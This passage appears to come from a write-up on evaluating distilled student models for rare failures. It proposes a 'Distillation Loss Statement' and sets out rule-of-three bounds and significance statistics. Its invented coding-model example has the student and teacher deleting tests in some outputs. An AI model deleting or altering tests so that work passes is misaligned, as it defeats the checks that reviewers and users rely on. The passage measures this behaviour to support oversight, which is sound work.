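6. **Look for failures that only the student has.** If the teacher's probabilities are available, run the teacher over the student's outputs and read those it finds least likely. They will include harmless oddities, but also behaviour that the student didn't get from the teacher.
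7. **Forecast the risk at the planned scale.** Treat any extrapolation as a reason to monitor or investigate further, because it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Wang proposes that developers publish the results in a Distillation Loss Statement, a short account of what the student kept and lost. It has eight items, shown here with invented entries for a coding model:

| Item | Example |
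|---|---|
| Deployment context | Fixing bugs in a company's code, with a person approving each change |
| Primary metric | Share of test problems solved: 71% for the teacher, 69% for the student |
| Critical abilities outside that metric | Leaving tests and users' files intact |
| Preservation targets | The teacher's responses to 5,000 failing tests, added to the training data |
| Stress distributions | Uncommon programming languages, and tests with no obvious fix |
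| Observed or unmeasured losses | The student deleted a test in 47 of 235,000 outputs and the teacher in 24. Nobody measured sessions longer than an hour |
| Accepted losses or intended differences | The higher rate of deleted tests, because a reviewer sees each deletion |
| Deployment implication | Unsuitable for use without a reviewer |

Wang doesn't set a general limit on acceptable losses, because a loss that is harmless in a creative-writing tool could be dangerous in a medical assistant. A difference can also be an improvement, such as when a student no longer has one of its teacher's failures. The statement would be most useful if it gave the number of outputs behind each rate, which Wang's template doesn't specifically require.

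If the student produced no failures, the report can give an upper limit on its failure rate. For 235,000 independent outputs and a judge that catches 80% of planted failures, the rule of three gives a 95% limit of

3 / (0.80 × 235,000), or about one in 63,000

The limit applies only to the named failure, on similar prompts and with the same settings. It also requires outputs drawn from the student itself. If a steered proposal produces no failures, the importance-sampling estimate is zero, but the student may still fail in ways the proposal never produces.

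A sample with no failures doesn't necessarily show that the student is safer than its teacher. If the teacher fails three times in 30,000 outputs and the student doesn't fail in the same number, the difference could easily be chance. If two equally safe models had three failures between them, all three would come from the same model a quarter of the time. When the student has no failures in a sample of equal size, the teacher needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Finding no failures also doesn't show that the student never fails. A model that produces a million outputs a day could fail about 16 times a day and still be within the limit of one in 63,000.
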